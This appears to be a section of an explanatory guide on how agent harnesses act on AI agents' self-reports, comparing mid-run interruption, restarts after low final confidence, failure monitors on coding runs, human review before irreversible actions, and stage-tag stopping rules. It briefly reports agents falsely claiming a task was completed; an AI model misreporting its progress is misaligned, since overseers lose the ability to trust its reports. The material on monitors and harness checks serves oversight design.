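An intervention raises the success rate when f > d/(r + d), where f is the share of tasks that would fail without it, r is the share of those tasks it fixes, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks it causes to fail. If AUQ's figures are shares of all tasks, it fixed 39% of failing tasks and caused 6% of successful ones to fail, so it would help wherever more than about 13% of tasks would otherwise fail.

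Other interruptions do much worse. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, they undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most four points. With a third model, interrupting just as often but at random steps caused about as much harm. Most of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer.

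The researchers recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interruptions, to estimate these rates. One of their agents had an 11% success rate, at which 50 tasks would yield only about five or six successes. Outcomes also vary between runs of the same task even without interruptions, so a team should repeat some tasks uninterrupted to see how many apparent rescues are luck.

The alternative is to let the run finish and then decide. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of this kind on web research. The harness restarts the task if the agent's final confidence is below a cutoff. It accepts the first answer that reaches the cutoff or, if none does within ten attempts, the most confident one. In one version, BrowseConf-Neg, the harness also gives the agent its earlier low-confidence answers and asks for a different one.

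With gpt-oss-120b on the English benchmark of hard-to-find facts, this version raised accuracy from 33.8% to 54.5%, using 3.9 attempts on average. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. But voting did better with DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese benchmark, at 59.9% against 54.3%. The stated confidence was far too high, but the method only needs confidence to rank answers well, because Ou and colleagues set the cutoff from accuracy on separate questions.

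Li and colleagues compared AUQ with BrowseConf-Neg using two models on three research benchmarks. They counted every step, including those used for reflection and repeated attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting with BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and its accuracy kept rising as they allowed more attempts.

Restarting had several advantages in these tasks. Final confidence was a much better guide than confidence during the run, and the agents already changed direction when a search failed, so an extra prompt to reconsider added little. Searching also leaves the web unchanged, so the next attempt can start cleanly. However, the comparison changed both the time of the decision and the response to low confidence, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from waiting and how much from a fresh attempt.

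### When work leaves lasting changes

Restarting is harder when an agent has already changed something. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the old work may be worth keeping. In the study, a small monitor stopped coding runs that looked likely to fail. Its cutoff was set on the expectation that it would also stop a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The same agent then tried again, either from scratch or with the option to inspect and apply the edits from the stopped run.

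For Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while offering the old edits raised it to 71.8%. Much of the difference came from good runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. Of these, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the old edits were available. Offering the old edits used 44% more tokens than an ordinary single run, while restarting from scratch used 18% more.

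These agents worked on code that the harness could reset, but in the migration, an agent restarted at step 61 would have no old database to copy from. Low confidence at the end would identify a failure that nobody could repair, and the tests of AUQ and BrowseConf described here didn't include that situation. Confidence during a run ranked outcomes better in terminal work than in web research, so early intervention might be more useful in terminal work, but Li and colleagues didn't test interventions on those tasks.

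The harness should therefore pause before an irreversible action, however confident the agent is. Calling a person is worthwhile when

chance of damage × chance that the person finds it × loss > cost of the person's time

Suppose 10% of migrations reach the deletion with a damaged copy, a reviewer notices 80% of those cases, and losing the orders costs $5,000. A review then prevents an expected loss of $400, so it is worth $50 of someone's time. A script that compares every copied order with its fingerprint would cost even less.

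### Letting stage reports control the harness

A harness can also fail by relying too much on an agent's report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 12 simulated two-step tasks, six times each, under different stopping rules. In one configuration, agents had to add a stage tag to every message, and the harness ended the run if a message had no tag or was tagged "completed". In another, the harness ignored tags and treated a message without a tool call as the end of the agent's turn.

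The configuration with tags completed 40.8% of the tasks and the other completed 53.8%. The 95% interval for this 13.0-point loss, mentioned earlier, is 7.1 to 19.4 points. The harness stopped agents far more often for a missing tag than for a false claim of completion. False claims ended only 1.6% of the runs with tags.

The loss combines the effects of the reporting instructions and the stopping rule, and it doesn't show that wrong tags caused any tasks to fail. Much of it comes from one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which completed two of 72 runs with tags and 51 without them. Without that model, the loss is about five points. Another model did 25 points better with tags.

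In a third configuration, the harness read the task's state directly and told the agent to continue if work remained. The agent completed 40.8% of tasks with one wording of that message and 81.1% with another that let it use default values for missing details. Knowing that a task is unfinished helps little if the agent is waiting for information that nobody will provide. When a tag is missing, a harness should check the task's state or ask the agent again before ending the run.

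### A procedure for acting on reports

1. **Protect what the agent can't restore.** Before an irreversible action, the harness makes a backup and checks the work that the action depends on. If it can't do both, it calls a person.
2. **Use an outside check where one exists.** A test, a count or a measured result takes priority over the agent's report, as measured signups did in Park and Choi's experiment.
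3. **Use a corrected report where no such check exists.** The harness applies the decision rule to the corrected probability, or to the plain success rate if the report adds nothing to it. In read-only work, it lets the run finish and restarts it if final confidence is low, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. **Call a person where failure is costly.** The expected loss that a review would prevent decides this, even when the agent is confident.
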